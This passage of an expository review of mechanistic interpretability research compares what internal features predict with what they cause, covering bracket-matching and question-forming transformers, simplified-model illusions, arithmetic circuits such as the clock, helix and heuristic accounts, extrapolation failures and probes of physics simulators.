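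The second population was 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. They had about 19 million parameters each, compared with at most 153,000 for the bracket models, and differed essentially only in random seed. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." The hierarchical rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

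Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins, and found them in 59 of the 79 models. Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule on the test sentences, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had the head. The head is informative, since about 45 of the 59 models with it followed the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. But it improves predictions only slightly, because about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule. Guessing "hierarchical" every time would be right for 67% of the models, and predicting from the head would be right for about 72%.

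### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

To test whether the bracket models depend on these patterns, Li and colleagues replaced the attention in every head with equal attention to all earlier positions. A model could in principle still check nesting after this change, because earlier work showed that uniform attention is enough to check whether brackets balance.

Li and colleagues grouped the models by the heads that were active on the test strings. After the ablation, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, as one would expect if they rely on spotting violations, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. Both types of head predict nesting about equally well, but the sign-matching heads make models follow the rule less. The pattern was the same when they replaced each head's attention with its average and when they ablated heads one at a time,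 though single heads had smaller effects.

The result depends on how Li and colleagues classified the heads. When they grouped models by the heads seen on training strings, which are the heads behind the predictions, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. The suppression therefore applies to heads that still match signs on the test strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads stop matching signs there. It is unclear why models develop heads that suppress nesting. Weight decay makes these heads more common, which is evidence against their being leftovers from early training. Li and colleagues conjecture that they are either a side effect of learning to nest or heads that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

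In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed the average score on the test sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed perfect. Those heads predict the rule without noticeably affecting it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, and do not claim it is typical.

Uniform-attention ablations substantially changed the bracket models' scores on the unusual test strings but reduced their accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup circuits that compensate for a missing part on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If so, an ablation that has no effect on the discovery distribution is poor evidence that the ablated part is unimportant.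 The correlation may also be weak partly because nearly every model stays close to perfect on ordinary strings, which leaves little variation for the other effect to correlate with.

### Simplified models that match until the inputs change

Researchers can also test a description of part of a model by running the description in place of that part. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first released in 2023), using small transformers trained to predict the next bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a pair, these models have to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket and match its type.

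The second attention layer finds the relevant earlier position by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier ones, and it attends most where they match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors with singular value decomposition and, separately, with clustering, fitting each method on 1,000 training sequences. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, so that researchers can keep a few and discard the rest. Clustering replaces each vector with the centre of its nearest cluster. Interpretability researchers often use methods like these to make a model's internal vectors easy to plot and explain.

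A simplified model that kept only four of the original's 32 dimensions made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket structures from the training set. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. When the nesting was deeper than in training, the original's accuracy dropped to about 75%. A simplified version with eight dimensions was less accurate still, and failed at depths 11 and 12 in some cases where the original succeeded.

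The errors suggest what the simplification lost. Matching brackets always have an even number of positions between them. The simplified vectors preserved whether a depth was odd or even but were worse at separating depths two apart, such as 4 and 6. This was enough for the shorter, familiar strings. Friedman and colleagues also suspect that the model uses extra directions for depths above ten, which singular value decomposition drops because the training strings never go that deep.

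Fitting the simplification on more varied data might therefore help, but only partly, because these methods first discard the features that account for the least variation, and such features can still matter for generalisation. A third simplification used no data. It gave all of the attention to the position with the highest score, and it matched the original model well except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. The original spreads some attention over other positions and makes mistakes as a result, so someone who relied on this description would have overestimated the original model.

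Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep and tested them on deeper Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When they simplified one attention head at a time to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the simplified model disagreed with the original more in the new languages than in Java. The gap was largest for names that appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. This head seemed to copy earlier text, which requires precise attention. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which a model can often guess from nearby characters.

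Not every shift produced a gap. The simplified code models matched the original about as well on more deeply nested Java functions as on ordinary ones. On a task of translating simple instructions into commands, simplified models matched the original about as well on new combinations with the verb "jump", but slightly less well on longer sequences. The type of shift alone doesn't predict whether a description will fail, since deeper nesting produced a gap in artificial bracket strings but not in real code.

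Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Friedman and colleagues mention early research on the retina that used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with those stimuli could not have revealed what these neurons do.

### Is prediction without causation a kind of understanding?

Li and colleagues distinguish between finding features that let us control a model and structures that let us simulate it, and they think success at either shows some understanding. Science usually tests a theory by its predictions about new conditions, but interpretability researchers mostly predict the effects of their own interventions on familiar inputs. Interventions are a less decisive test than their reputation suggests, because several explanations can often account for the same result, and features that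 are causal on one dataset may not be on another.

This position is a form of instrumentalism, the view that a scientific model has to predict well and need not describe hidden causes. On this view, hierarchical structure belongs in our account of the network if we can use it to predict what the network will do. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation*, likewise want interpretability claims to be predictive, as well as falsifiable and reproducible.

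*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case by analogy with medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease well before anyone had worked out the biology. The paper's markers measure the geometry of each image class in a classifier's activations and are computed without out-of-distribution data. The paper applies them to 20 image-recognition architectures, each with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights were more accurate on the original task, but in architectures where the older weights had higher marker values, those weights transferred better to new classes.

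The causal reply is that such a correlation can come from a common cause. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer whose activations predict refusal only because a concept in an earlier layer affects both. Changing the activations would then not affect refusal. In the bracket models, depth and weight decay are obvious common causes because they affect both the attention patterns and the rule. Li and colleagues partly answer this by predicting the rule in unfamiliar settings, where the score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 but stayed well above chance. The question models all had the same settings, so any common cause there must lie in how the individual runs unfolded.

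Joshi and colleagues' objection to proxies applies here too. If a new training method produced hierarchical heads for some other reason, the heads might stop predicting the nesting rule. We could not have foreseen this from the original data, but we might have if we had known the mechanism. Causes may also be better predictors in actual language models, since *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that features with a distinctive causal role predicted correct answers most robustly.

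Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, and much of this disagreement depends on which decision is being made. A correlation is enough for choosing among finished models made in the usual way, but not for changing one. If a developer has 50 trained bracket models and wants one that nests, choosing a model with a hierarchical head is sensible whether or not the head causes the nesting. If the developer has only one model and wants it to nest more reliably, strengthening its sign-matching heads would probably make it nest less reliably, even though models with those heads tend to nest.

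These heads help researchers tell which rule a model follows before they test it on inputs where the rules give different answers. But the heads are poor candidates for fundamental primitives, meaning basic units of the computation that carries out the rule. In the question models, ablating them gave no evidence that the model uses them in that computation, and in the bracket models some of them interfere with it.

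### From a population to a single model

People who want to understand a deployed system usually have only one model, with no population of similar models to compare it with. The question models show how much weaker the evidence is in that case. One could test the claim that a particular model follows the hierarchical rule by checking whether it has the predictive head. The claim passes for about 45 of the 53 models that follow the rule, but also for about 14 of the 26 that don't, so the rate at which false claims pass, q in the earlier Bayes calculation, is about 0.54. If half of all models followed the rule, finding the head in one of them would raise the probability that it does from 0.50 to only about 0.61. In the bracket models, the presence of the head is stronger evidence, but its absence still leaves a lot of doubt about whether a model follows the rule.

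The researchers had also defined the counting and nesting rules in advance, so they could construct strings on which the two disagree. Nobody has a complete list of the rules that fit a large language model's training data, so it is hard to know which inputs would separate them. The list was incomplete even for brackets, and Li and colleagues found the first-symbol heuristic only because they compared the models' answers string by string.

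Finally, the models are very small. Li and colleagues expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger models and random variation between runs to shrink but not disappear, which would leave less for a population study to explain. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps than they found.

There is some evidence that predictions from internals are harder to make on large models. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This task differs from predicting which of two rules a model has learned, and a transcript already contains a lot of information. Still, it is useful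 to compare predictions made with and without access to internals, because internal evidence is most valuable when it improves the prediction.

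## Arithmetic and other tasks with larger or unseen numbers

In arithmetic, researchers know the right answer to every problem, even those far from the training data. They can often write down several algorithms that would produce it, and compare a network's mistakes on larger numbers with the mistakes each algorithm would make. They can't make this comparison for modular addition, one of the cases they understand best, because it has no larger numbers to test.

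### Addition as rotation

Modular addition wraps around at a number called the modulus. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers learn to do it by turning addition into rotation about a circle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. To find 9 + 5, a network can combine the coordinates of the two points using the standard trigonometric identities:

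cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° cos 150° − sin 270° sin 150° = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° cos 150° + cos 270° sin 150° ≈ 0.87

The result is the point at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To score a candidate answer, the network in effect rotates this point back by the candidate's number of hours and takes the cosine of the remaining angle. Candidate 2 gets a score of 1, and candidates 1 and 3 each get 0.87.

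That margin is narrow, and it would be far narrower with a large modulus. The networks widen it by using several circles that turn at different speeds, which *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls key frequencies. Suppose a second circle turns 150° per hour instead of 30°. The right answer still scores 1 on this circle, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

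Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases, in which the network first memorises its training pairs, then forms the rotation circuit, and finally loses the memorised answers. Held-out pairs are a good test of whether the network does more than memorise, because a lookup table has no entries for them.

Held-out pairs in modular addition test new combinations of familiar numbers, not extrapolation to unseen ones. In the version that *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes, the modulus is 113, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. If researchers choose the training pairs at random, every number from 0 to 112 almost certainly still occurs in some of them. Researchers also cannot test the network on 113, because it has no input token for that number, and 113 is equivalent to 0 in addition modulo 113.

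### Clock and pizza

Zhong and colleagues later named this algorithm the clock. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that they also found some networks learn a different one, the pizza. Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on circles, but the pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 9 and 5, the points are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5), and their midpoint is about (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210°, which is half of 270° + 150°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, or equivalently 60°, so the answer is again 2. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) cites a finding by Yip and colleagues that the network's MLP layers, which process each position separately, do this doubling by a kind of numerical integration.

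Both algorithms can be right on all 12,769 pairs, so researchers have to look at intermediate quantities to tell which one a network uses. In the clock algorithm, the combined point is always at distance 1 from the centre. In the pizza algorithm, the distance depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 7, 9 + 5 and 10 + 4 all give 2, but the distances are 1, 0.5 and 0. With an odd modulus such as 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the midpoint never reaches the centre. Researchers can therefore compare familiar pairs with the same answer and check whether the network's output favours that answer less as the numbers move apart.

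Even then, a network may not use just one of the two algorithms, because Zhong and colleagues found that a network can run several in parallel. The circles are more likely to be universal than either way of combining them, since *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that networks form circles whichever of the two algorithms they use.

### Intermediate results that the network doesn't pass on

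A network can also contain the intermediate results of an algorithm without using them as the algorithm would. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B.

The answer is the remainder when the whole-number part of N/Bᴰ is divided by B. For N = 200, B = 16 and D = 1, N/Bᴰ is 12.5, so the answer is 12. For D = 0, the answer is 8.

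The numbers (N) ranged from 0 to 999 and the bases (B) from 2 to 30. For each network's final test, Darade and Thorat selected 100 numbers and 5 bases, and held out only the problems that paired a selected number with a selected base. The networks averaged 99.83% on these problems. Each selected number had appeared in training with other bases, so the test covered new pairings within the trained range. Darade and Thorat acknowledge that the result "does not prove unbounded algorithmic generalization".

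A base of 35 would go beyond that range. But these networks process a base one digit at a time, and their training included a 3 in the tens place (in 30) and a 5 in the units place (in 25). Testing them on 35 could therefore be extrapolation to a larger number that only requires recombining familiar digits.

Linear probes found the intermediate results that the formula suggests. At the position where the network reads D, a probe recovered N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A linear fit to the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.50. These probes worked on problems that the networks had never trained on. But probes on untrained networks also recovered several of the quantities, in some cases nearly as well.

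To test whether the network uses N / Bᴰ from this position, Darade and Thorat replaced the information the output positions receive from it with the corresponding information from another run. Suppose the original problem has N = 200, B = 16 and D = 1, and the other run differs only in having N = 100. If the output positions relied on the quotient, the answer should change from 12 to 6. Changing only N or only B never altered the answer, whereas changing only D made the networks give the other run's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions seem to get little from this position except which digit to report.

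A search for a small set of connections that could do most of the task was consistent with this. The routes for N, B and D stayed mostly separate until the output, and accuracy with only those routes was 93.4%. On the route Darade and Thorat tested, a quantity that probes read very accurately has no detectable effect. They have not worked out what happens at the output positions, so they do not rule out that the network computes the formula there.

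### Larger, or only unfamiliar?

Unlike modular addition, ordinary functions can be tested on larger inputs. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, gave transformers example pairs (x, g(x)) from an unknown polynomial and asked for its value at a new x. The transformer has to work out the function from the examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. According to one influential account, transformers do this by running a learning algorithm internally, such as gradient descent or least squares. Least squares would recover a straight line from two exact points and extend it to any x.

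In one experiment, a network trained on lines with x between 0 and 1 was tested on f(x) = 1.5x + 1.5, whose slope and intercept were within the training range. The network was accurate for x between 0 and 1 but failed abruptly when x moved outside that interval.

To check whether large inputs alone caused the failure, Naim and colleagues trained a network on x between 0 and 1 and tested it on x between −1 and 0. Accuracy still fell sharply, even though the test inputs were no larger in magnitude than the training inputs.

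| Test inputs, after training on 0 to 1 | Outside the range? | Larger in size? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | no | no |
| −1 to 0 | yes | no |
| 1 to 2 | yes | yes |

The network also failed between −1 and 0, where the inputs were unfamiliar but no larger than those in training. This suggests that unfamiliarity is enough to cause the failure and that size alone does not explain it. A test between 1 and 2 cannot separate these explanations, because those inputs are both larger and unfamiliar. Any claim that a network or a feature breaks down because of magnitude therefore needs a comparison with inputs that are just as unfamiliar but no larger.

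Claims of success need a similar control. If a direction in a network gives a higher reading for 900 than for 90, it may represent magnitude or only the number of digits. Comparing the readings for 100 and 900, which have the same number of digits, would help distinguish these explanations.

The control by Naim and colleagues is limited because it also changes the sign of the inputs. Another option is to leave a gap in the training data, for example by training a network to add using every number from 0 to 99 except 40 to 49, then testing it on 45. This keeps the sign and size of the inputs within the training range, but it is an easier test because the network has seen numbers on both sides of the gap. Failure at 45 would show that the network can fail even without larger numbers. If it succeeded at 45 but failed at 150, either size or distance from the training data could be the cause.

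The control shows that a change of range is enough to cause failure, but it doesn't show that larger magnitudes are harmless. In their main experiments, Naim and colleagues trained networks with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then drew the coefficients from wider ranges. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in the original range, 0.04 when the coefficients ran from −2 to 2, and 27 when they ran from −10 to 10. Part of this rise occurs because the values being predicted are larger. As a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, the error rose from about 0.00002 to 0.02 and then 0.65. The "cliff" they describe is therefore mostly at the edge of the training range, and the relative error climbs more gradually after that.

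Another test of the least-squares explanation multiplied every example value by ten, which would multiply a least-squares prediction by ten. The transformers' predictions grew by much less, which counts against the explanation. Even if they had passed, the result would not have singled out least squares. Kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves without assuming a polynomial, also scales its predictions almost perfectly, because they are weighted sums of the example values.

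These networks normalise the final vector before reading a prediction from it, and Naim and colleagues prove that this puts a fixed limit on the size of any prediction. Any non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds that limit, so the network must fail somewhere even if every earlier step is correct. To test whether the limit explained the failures they had found, they trained a network without the final normalisation. It was just as accurate in the original range but still had an error of 36 in the widest range, so the limit was not the only cause.

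Another possible cause of the failure is concentrated attention. When the new x lay far outside the training range, the first layer attended to the equivalent of about two positions instead of spreading its attention over many examples. But flattening the attention, either after training or throughout it, did not restore accuracy, so these interventions do not show that concentrated attention is the main cause.

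Problems can also become larger without containing larger numbers. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, trained transformers on networks of linked calculations with up to 32 variables and tested them with up to 128. The arithmetic was modular, so all values stayed between 0 and 22. Standard transformers that learned to write out their steps lost accuracy quickly as the problems grew, while a modified design solved the larger problems perfectly. The modified design applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for larger problems. The results show that it can repeat a procedure further than in training, but the experiment did not test larger numbers.

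### Wrong answers that follow a rule

A network's errors can follow a regular pattern that its accuracy score doesn't show. In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers. The networks reached almost 100% accuracy on new three-digit problems and 0% on longer ones.

Yet the wrong answers were predictable. For 1,349 + 2,705 the network gave 1,054, which is 349 + 705. Across all pairs of numbers below 10,000, its output matched

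(a mod 1,000) + (b mod 1,000),

which is what we get by deleting everything above the hundreds digit and adding the rest. The same formula held when they extended the test to numbers of up to 10⁶ and 10⁷. A network that multiplied three-digit numbers made the corresponding error, and answered 3,128 × 4,256 with the product of 128 and 256.

Xu and colleagues padded shorter numbers with zeros, so the thousands position contained a zero in every training example. They suggest that the network learned to ignore any digit there because training never rewarded it for using that position.

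In another version, every training number had a zero in the tens place. When tested on numbers such as 347, the network treated the tens digit as zero, so 347 counted as 307. It got every such problem wrong, even though 347 is smaller than some numbers that fit the training pattern, such as 907. Again, the failures depended on which digit positions had stayed constant in training, not on the size of the numbers.

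A wrong answer can support a description of a network, as it did for the adder that output 119 for 150 + 20. The answer 1,054 supports "the network adds the last three digits of any number", but this describes only input and output, not how the network adds those digits.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in small models of three sizes and thought it might extend to large language models. That seems doubtful for this particular error, because the thousands digit is not always zero when a model's training text includes numbers of many lengths.

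### Numbers inside pretrained language models

The training range of a pretrained language model is hard to define, but researchers can still check whether a finding holds outside the numbers they studied. Two studies of overlapping sets of models gave quite different descriptions of how the models add.

| Study | Models | Numbers | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1-8B | adding 0 to 99; representations from 0 to 360 | no addition above 99; the representation changes at 100 |
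| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 0 to 1,000 in Llama 3-8B, for inputs and results | none beyond single-token numbers |

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a number's representation as a generalised helix. It combines a straight line, along which numbers increase, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, the circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even.

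To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they replaced its activation for the first number in an addition problem with the helix's fit for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21 on average. The real activation for that number raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no causal effect, so the result isn't just due to the helix being flexible enough to fit anything.

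They propose that GPT-J then adds with a form of the clock algorithm. Attention heads copy the two helices to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The helix for the sum accounts for the model's internal state well. But they could not isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. The evidence is therefore stronger for some kind of rotation than for the clock algorithm in particular.

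"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" fits a helix to GPT-J's representations of numbers up to 99. Across numbers from 0 to 360, the representations jump sharply at 100 along their direction of greatest variation. The paper takes this to mean that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. One of the helix's circles has a period of 100, chosen partly because we write numbers in base 10. The numbers being added go around this circle only once, so they can't show whether it repeats. The sums go up to 198, so they go around it nearly twice.

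The helix also does not capture everything about numbers below 100. On whole-number division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, it preserved less of what the model uses than a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that other tasks may use additional structure.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a "bag of heuristics" instead. They found that about 200 neurons in each of Llama 3-8B's middle and late MLP layers are enough to account for most of the model's performance on a given operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that match it. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. If another neuron favoured every answer ending in 8, the two together would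 favour 158, 168 and 178 the most. With enough such neurons, the correct answer, 158, gets the highest score.

They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into heuristics of this kind. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. So the model makes mistakes on familiar-sized numbers even where it has plenty of relevant heuristics.

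The two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 3 can be described either as a heuristic or as reading the helix's circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's important neurons tends to repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Discussing earlier work on such periodic features, Nikankin and colleagues accept that the features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. Neither the helix nor the individual heuristic is clearly the basic unit, because the helix divides into a line and several circles, and each heuristic has little effect alone.

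Both studies' findings also depend on tokenization, because they use only numbers that the model receives as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2-9B, which tokenizes each digit separately, needs further steps to combine the digits into a number. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might differ for such a model. A feature that one model uses for single-token numbers may have no counterpart in a model that splits numbers into digits.

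Tokenization also complicates tests with larger numbers. Llama 3.1-8B encodes each number up to 999 as one token, so a test above 999 changes the format as well as the size, and either change could cause a failure. A cleaner test would add three-digit numbers whose sums stay below 1,000. These numbers are larger than those on which Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their account of addition, but each is still a single token.

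The model's mistakes on such a test could also help tell the descriptions apart. The circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 determine only the last two digits of a sum, so the hundreds digit has to come from the line or from something the helix leaves out. If the circles carry over to three-digit numbers and the line does not, the model should tend to be wrong by multiples of 100, for example answering 350 + 420 with 670 or 870. A bag of heuristics does not by itself imply this pattern, since its errors should depend on which neurons contribute too little on a particular problem.

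## Models of physical systems and time series

A researcher who finds a feature in a language model has no independent list of basic units to compare it with. For physical systems, researchers have something closer to such a list. For example, a pendulum's motion follows from its angle, its speed and gravity, and without friction its energy stays constant. Researchers can calculate these quantities from the simulation that produced the training data and check whether the network's features match them.

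A feature can still be a basic unit of the network despite a mismatch, because the same motion can have several correct descriptions. Kepler described a planet's path as an ellipse. Newton derived it moment by moment from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, both descriptions predict the same path.

### Ellipses or forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 on up to 20 billion tokens of planetary positions. Its predictions were highly accurate, but according to a summary in *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), its internal representations did not encode the inverse-square law of gravity.

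Vafa and colleagues used a transfer test they call an inductive bias probe. They fit the trained network separately to many small synthetic datasets consistent with the physics, and looked at how each fitted network extrapolated to other inputs. The extrapolations show which functions the network's earlier training favours. If that training had produced Newtonian mechanics, these should be functions of Newtonian quantities. A negative result means that the network does not readily reuse Newtonian mechanics on new tasks, but it does not show that the network contains nothing Newtonian.

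Liu and colleagues got a different result by changing the training setup. The original setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own learned vector. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated vectors, so the network had to learn from data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly; a linear probe on the vectors recovered each coordinate with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot reliably calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

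Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network continuous coordinates. They added noise to the training sequences, because small errors otherwise build up as a network continues from its own predictions. With these changes, the network learned to fit ellipses to the planet's past positions, as Kepler did. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces.

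So the original failure came at least partly from the training setup, not from a general inability of transformers. The later result also counts against treating either ellipses or forces as universal units, since the length of the attention window determined which one the network learned. A short window makes ellipses harder to learn, because a network cannot fit a curve to positions outside its window. But it doesn't rule them out, because two successive positions still determine the entire ellipse if the sun's mass and the time step are fixed.

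A sudden push to the planet would distinguish a network that fits one ellipse to a long history from one that calculates forces from the latest positions. An unusually large orbit would not, because both would predict an ellipse there too. In the units that Liu and colleagues use, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed 1. If a push along its path raises the speed to 1.2, the planet moves onto an ellipse with a semi-major axis (half its longest diameter) of 1.79 and an eccentricity of 0.44. Both orbits fall within the ranges of their simulated dataset, so only the switch between orbits is new. After the push, the network that fits an ellipse should make wrong predictions, while the one that calculates forces should follow the new orbit.

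### Energy that a network encodes but does not use

A probe can recover a physical quantity that a network doesn't use, like the quotient in Darade and Thorat's networks. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe recovered the energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the hidden layer's value along the energy direction with the value from another state and ran the network for one step. If the network relied on energy, its prediction should have shifted in line with the inserted value, but the correlation between the two was −0.01.

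Next they trained a new readout on the same frozen activations to output the pendulum's turning point, which depends only on its energy. The same replacement gave a correlation of 0.97. Their explanation is that the angle and speed already determine the next state, so a network that predicts it does not need the energy. They found the same pattern in Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters. Kinetic energy was readable with an R² of 0.92, but replacing it gave a correlation of 0.06 for the model's own prediction and 0.85 for a new readout.

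The result for the new readout is less surprising. Liao and Cao chose the direction because it predicts energy, so a readout trained to output an equivalent of energy is likely to depend on it.

The near-zero result may not rule out that the network uses energy, because a signed correlation can miss effects that cancel out. A pendulum passing its lowest point has the same energy at a velocity of +2 or −2. More energy would change these velocities to +2.2 and −2.2, so the changes average to zero even if the network uses energy in both cases. Measuring the size of the change regardless of sign would avoid this cancellation.

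Liao and Cao also compared twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. Probes decoded the relevant quantity perfectly in all twelve, but six models failed when the shortcut stopped working. The replacement test separated these six from the six that succeeded. The reported correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.97, but the models fall into two tight groups, so it mostly reflects the difference between the groups rather than an ability to forecast accuracy precisely.

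### Sparse features and physical quantities

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, applied SAEs to physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by reducing how much their output violates it. The study covers six equation setups, with three networks per setup and three SAEs per network. For each physical quantity, they looked for the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Across the six setups, the best correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.95.

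The features changed with the SAE's random seed, as they do in language models. After matching the features of two SAEs as closely as possible, Patil and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is not far above chance, since the best matches between two dictionaries of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would average about 0.25. Patil and colleagues accordingly claim only that the features align with physical concepts and have a localised effect on the output, not that they are physical variables.

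The evidence for the localised effect is weaker than it looks. They remove a fraction α of a feature from the last hidden layer, and the output then changes by

Δu = α z (W·d),

where z is the feature's activity at that point in space and time, d is its direction and W contains the output weights. W·d is the same everywhere, so the output changes most where the feature is most active, whatever the feature represents. Doubling α always doubles the change. The paper presents the first fact as mechanistic evidence and checks the second experimentally, but both hold by construction.

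The paper compared the selected features with control features of similar average activity, a test they could have failed. By the paper's definition of its score, the selected features had more concentrated effects than the controls in two setups and less concentrated effects in four, although the paper describes positive scores as successes.

The highest correlation, 0.95, came from a network that failed to model a wave moving at speed 30, with an error of about 95%. Its best feature tracked x − 30t, which stays constant for an observer moving with the wave. Patil and colleagues conclude that the network had learned this invariant even though its solution was poor. But if position and time cover ranges of similar length, x − 30t varies almost entirely with time and has a correlation above 0.99 with −30t, so a feature that tracked only time would score nearly as well.

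Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, studied Walrus, a much larger model with 1.3 billion parameters. Walrus was trained on simulations of nineteen physical scenarios, including fluids, plasmas and sound. They trained an SAE with 22,528 features on a middle layer and examined shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. Their reference quantity was enstrophy, which measures the total local spinning in the fluid.

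The best feature's activity had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. But about 10% of all features (6% according to a figure caption in the paper) passed the significance threshold of 0.30, so the correlation with enstrophy is not limited to a few features. The threshold came from shuffling the enstrophy values in time, which is a lenient comparison. If a feature's activity and the enstrophy both drift steadily during a simulation, they will correlate whether or not the feature is related to rotation.

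Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also compared simulations with different viscosity and mixing properties. Several features activated in similar regions of two simulations at an early time step, but the activations became less similar at later ones. They say this could mean either that Walrus has no stable feature for those regions or that an SAE on one layer misses it, and they advise caution about claims that such models have learned physics.

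The data preparation also limits what researchers can learn about magnitude from these features. The software centres each activation, then divides it by its length before passing it to the SAE, so two activations that differ only in their distance from the centre produce identical features.

### Steering storms and wakes

Fear and colleagues used steering vectors to intervene on Walrus in *Physics Steering* (2025), which describes the result as causal control of concepts across physical domains. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald did not intervene on the model, but their finding is compatible with this result, because a direction can steer a simulated flow even if an SAE does not isolate it as one stable feature.

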